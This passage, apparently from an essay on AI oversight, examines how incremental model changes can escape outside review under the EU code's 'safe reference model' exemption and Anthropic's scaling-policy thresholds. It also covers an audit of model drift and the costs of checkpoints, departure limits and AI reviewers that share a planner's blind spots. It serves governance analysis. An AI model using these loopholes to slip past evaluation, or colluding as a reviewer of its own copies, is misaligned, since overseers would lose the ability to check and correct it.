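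A company that signs must assess a model's risks in full before putting it on the market. This normally includes tests by independent outsiders, but the company can skip them for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may also disregard minor "increases in capabilities compared to the safe reference model" if they do not materially raise the risk.

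The code does not state outright whether a model that qualified this way can become the reference for the next one. If it can, then after ten releases that each gained one point on a test, the latest model could score ten points above any model that outsiders had examined. The code requires a reference model to have completed the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the code appeared. It also describes the skipped checks as parts of the full assessment, which suggests that a model that skipped them cannot be a reference. This reading fits the text better and would prevent the gains from accumulating without outside examination.

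After a release, the company must update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". This test applies to the justification in the report, so several small changes should count together. A company might still assess each round of extra training separately and find none material.

As a further safeguard, a company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools "have not changed", so even small changes rule out this exemption. Other exemptions apply, including one for models that are similarly safe or safer.

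On paper, the European Commission's code measures change mainly from a fully assessed model or the last report, which is better than measuring from the last release. In a full assessment, companies judge risk mostly against fixed capability levels. But they set those levels themselves and can revise them, and they don't have to repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate".

#### Anthropic's policy

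According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like the one Anthropic introduced in 2023. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, uses old baselines for two of its thresholds.

One threshold concerns AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The policy's example of a baseline is a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023". Comparing each model with the previous one instead might show a modest gain every time and never reach the threshold.

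Another threshold depends partly on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. Anthropic compares the current pace with two rates of progress without significant help from AI, the rate it would expect and the fastest it has observed over at least three model generations. If the pace rose by 20 percent a year, comparing each year with the previous one would never show a doubling, but after four years the pace would be 2.07 times the original.

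The policy also calls for reports on the overall level of risk, which are closer to a whole-system review than to a check of one release. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic suggests that a developer might submit "a single analysis covering a broad category of models" instead of a new one for each release. This would save work, but the category would need firm limits, or each release could stretch it slightly.

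Anthropic has revised the policy itself eight times. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. GovAI thought that, on balance, being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments a company would not follow. Whether or not the decision was wise, Anthropic made it openly, as rebaselining requires.

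Small edits attract less attention. Anthropic (2026) described two changes in version 3.1 as minor, and they may well have been. Someone has to compare the latest version with the first to see the combined effect of all the edits, and Anthropic's changelog makes that comparison easier.

#### Models that change between releases

A model can also change while keeping its name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year after the first audit, only one of the four original models was still available under its old name through the same service. That model's preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

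Facchini recommends recording the exact model version behind every response and repeating an audit whenever the model changes. Staged execution needs the same record. If a provider replaces the model between the fifth and sixth stages, the reviewer's earlier approvals were based on a different model's behavior, so the change should trigger a checkpoint.

### What the rules cost

If the records agent needs ten minutes for each of its 12 stages and a person takes two hours to answer at each checkpoint, a two-hour job will take 26 hours. To reduce the delay, software can keep a running total and call a person only when the total is about to pass a set level. With levels of 5 and 10 percent, the agent would need a person before the third stage and again before the sixth.

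Fewer interruptions should also reduce fatigue. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than early in a session. But a reviewer needs longer to understand five stages of work than to read one command, and a company that allows only a minute for the review will get little benefit.

Companies may use AI systems as reviewers to save time, but these reviewers can make the same errors as the planner. Drexler wanted diverse, independent evaluators, but a developer could fill all the separate roles he described with copies of one model. Suppose a planner makes a serious mistake in 10 plans out of 100. An evaluator that catches 90 percent of mistakes would miss one of those 10. An evaluator that shares half of the planner's blind spots would miss at least five, and more copies of it would miss the same five.

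Using another company's model may not be enough. Facchini tested models from five providers, and founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs. A program that counts altered records is free of this bias, and so is Dalrymple's proof checker, but both check only what somebody thought to specify.

A limit on departures will also block some good revisions. Suppose the agent finds 9,000 phone numbers without a country code and correctly adds the codes. The company would want this correction, but it would use 9 of the 10 percentage points the limit allows. The person in charge of the whole plan can add the correction to the plan so that it no longer counts as a departure. This takes time, and if that person agrees to every request, the limit will no longer restrain anything.

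Returning to a saved state can also discard valid work and data. Restoring the whole database after five stages would undo the work on 90,000 sound records and erase any orders customers had placed since the save. Restoring only the 10,000 altered records may be better, which is possible if the system has logged which ones they are.

For a short task that is easy to reverse, most of these rules would create more work than they saved. Drexler made a similar exception for narrow tasks, which he thought a single agent could do efficiently without causing problems. For example, an agent that sorts one person's holiday photographs needs a backup copy of them but probably no other safeguards.
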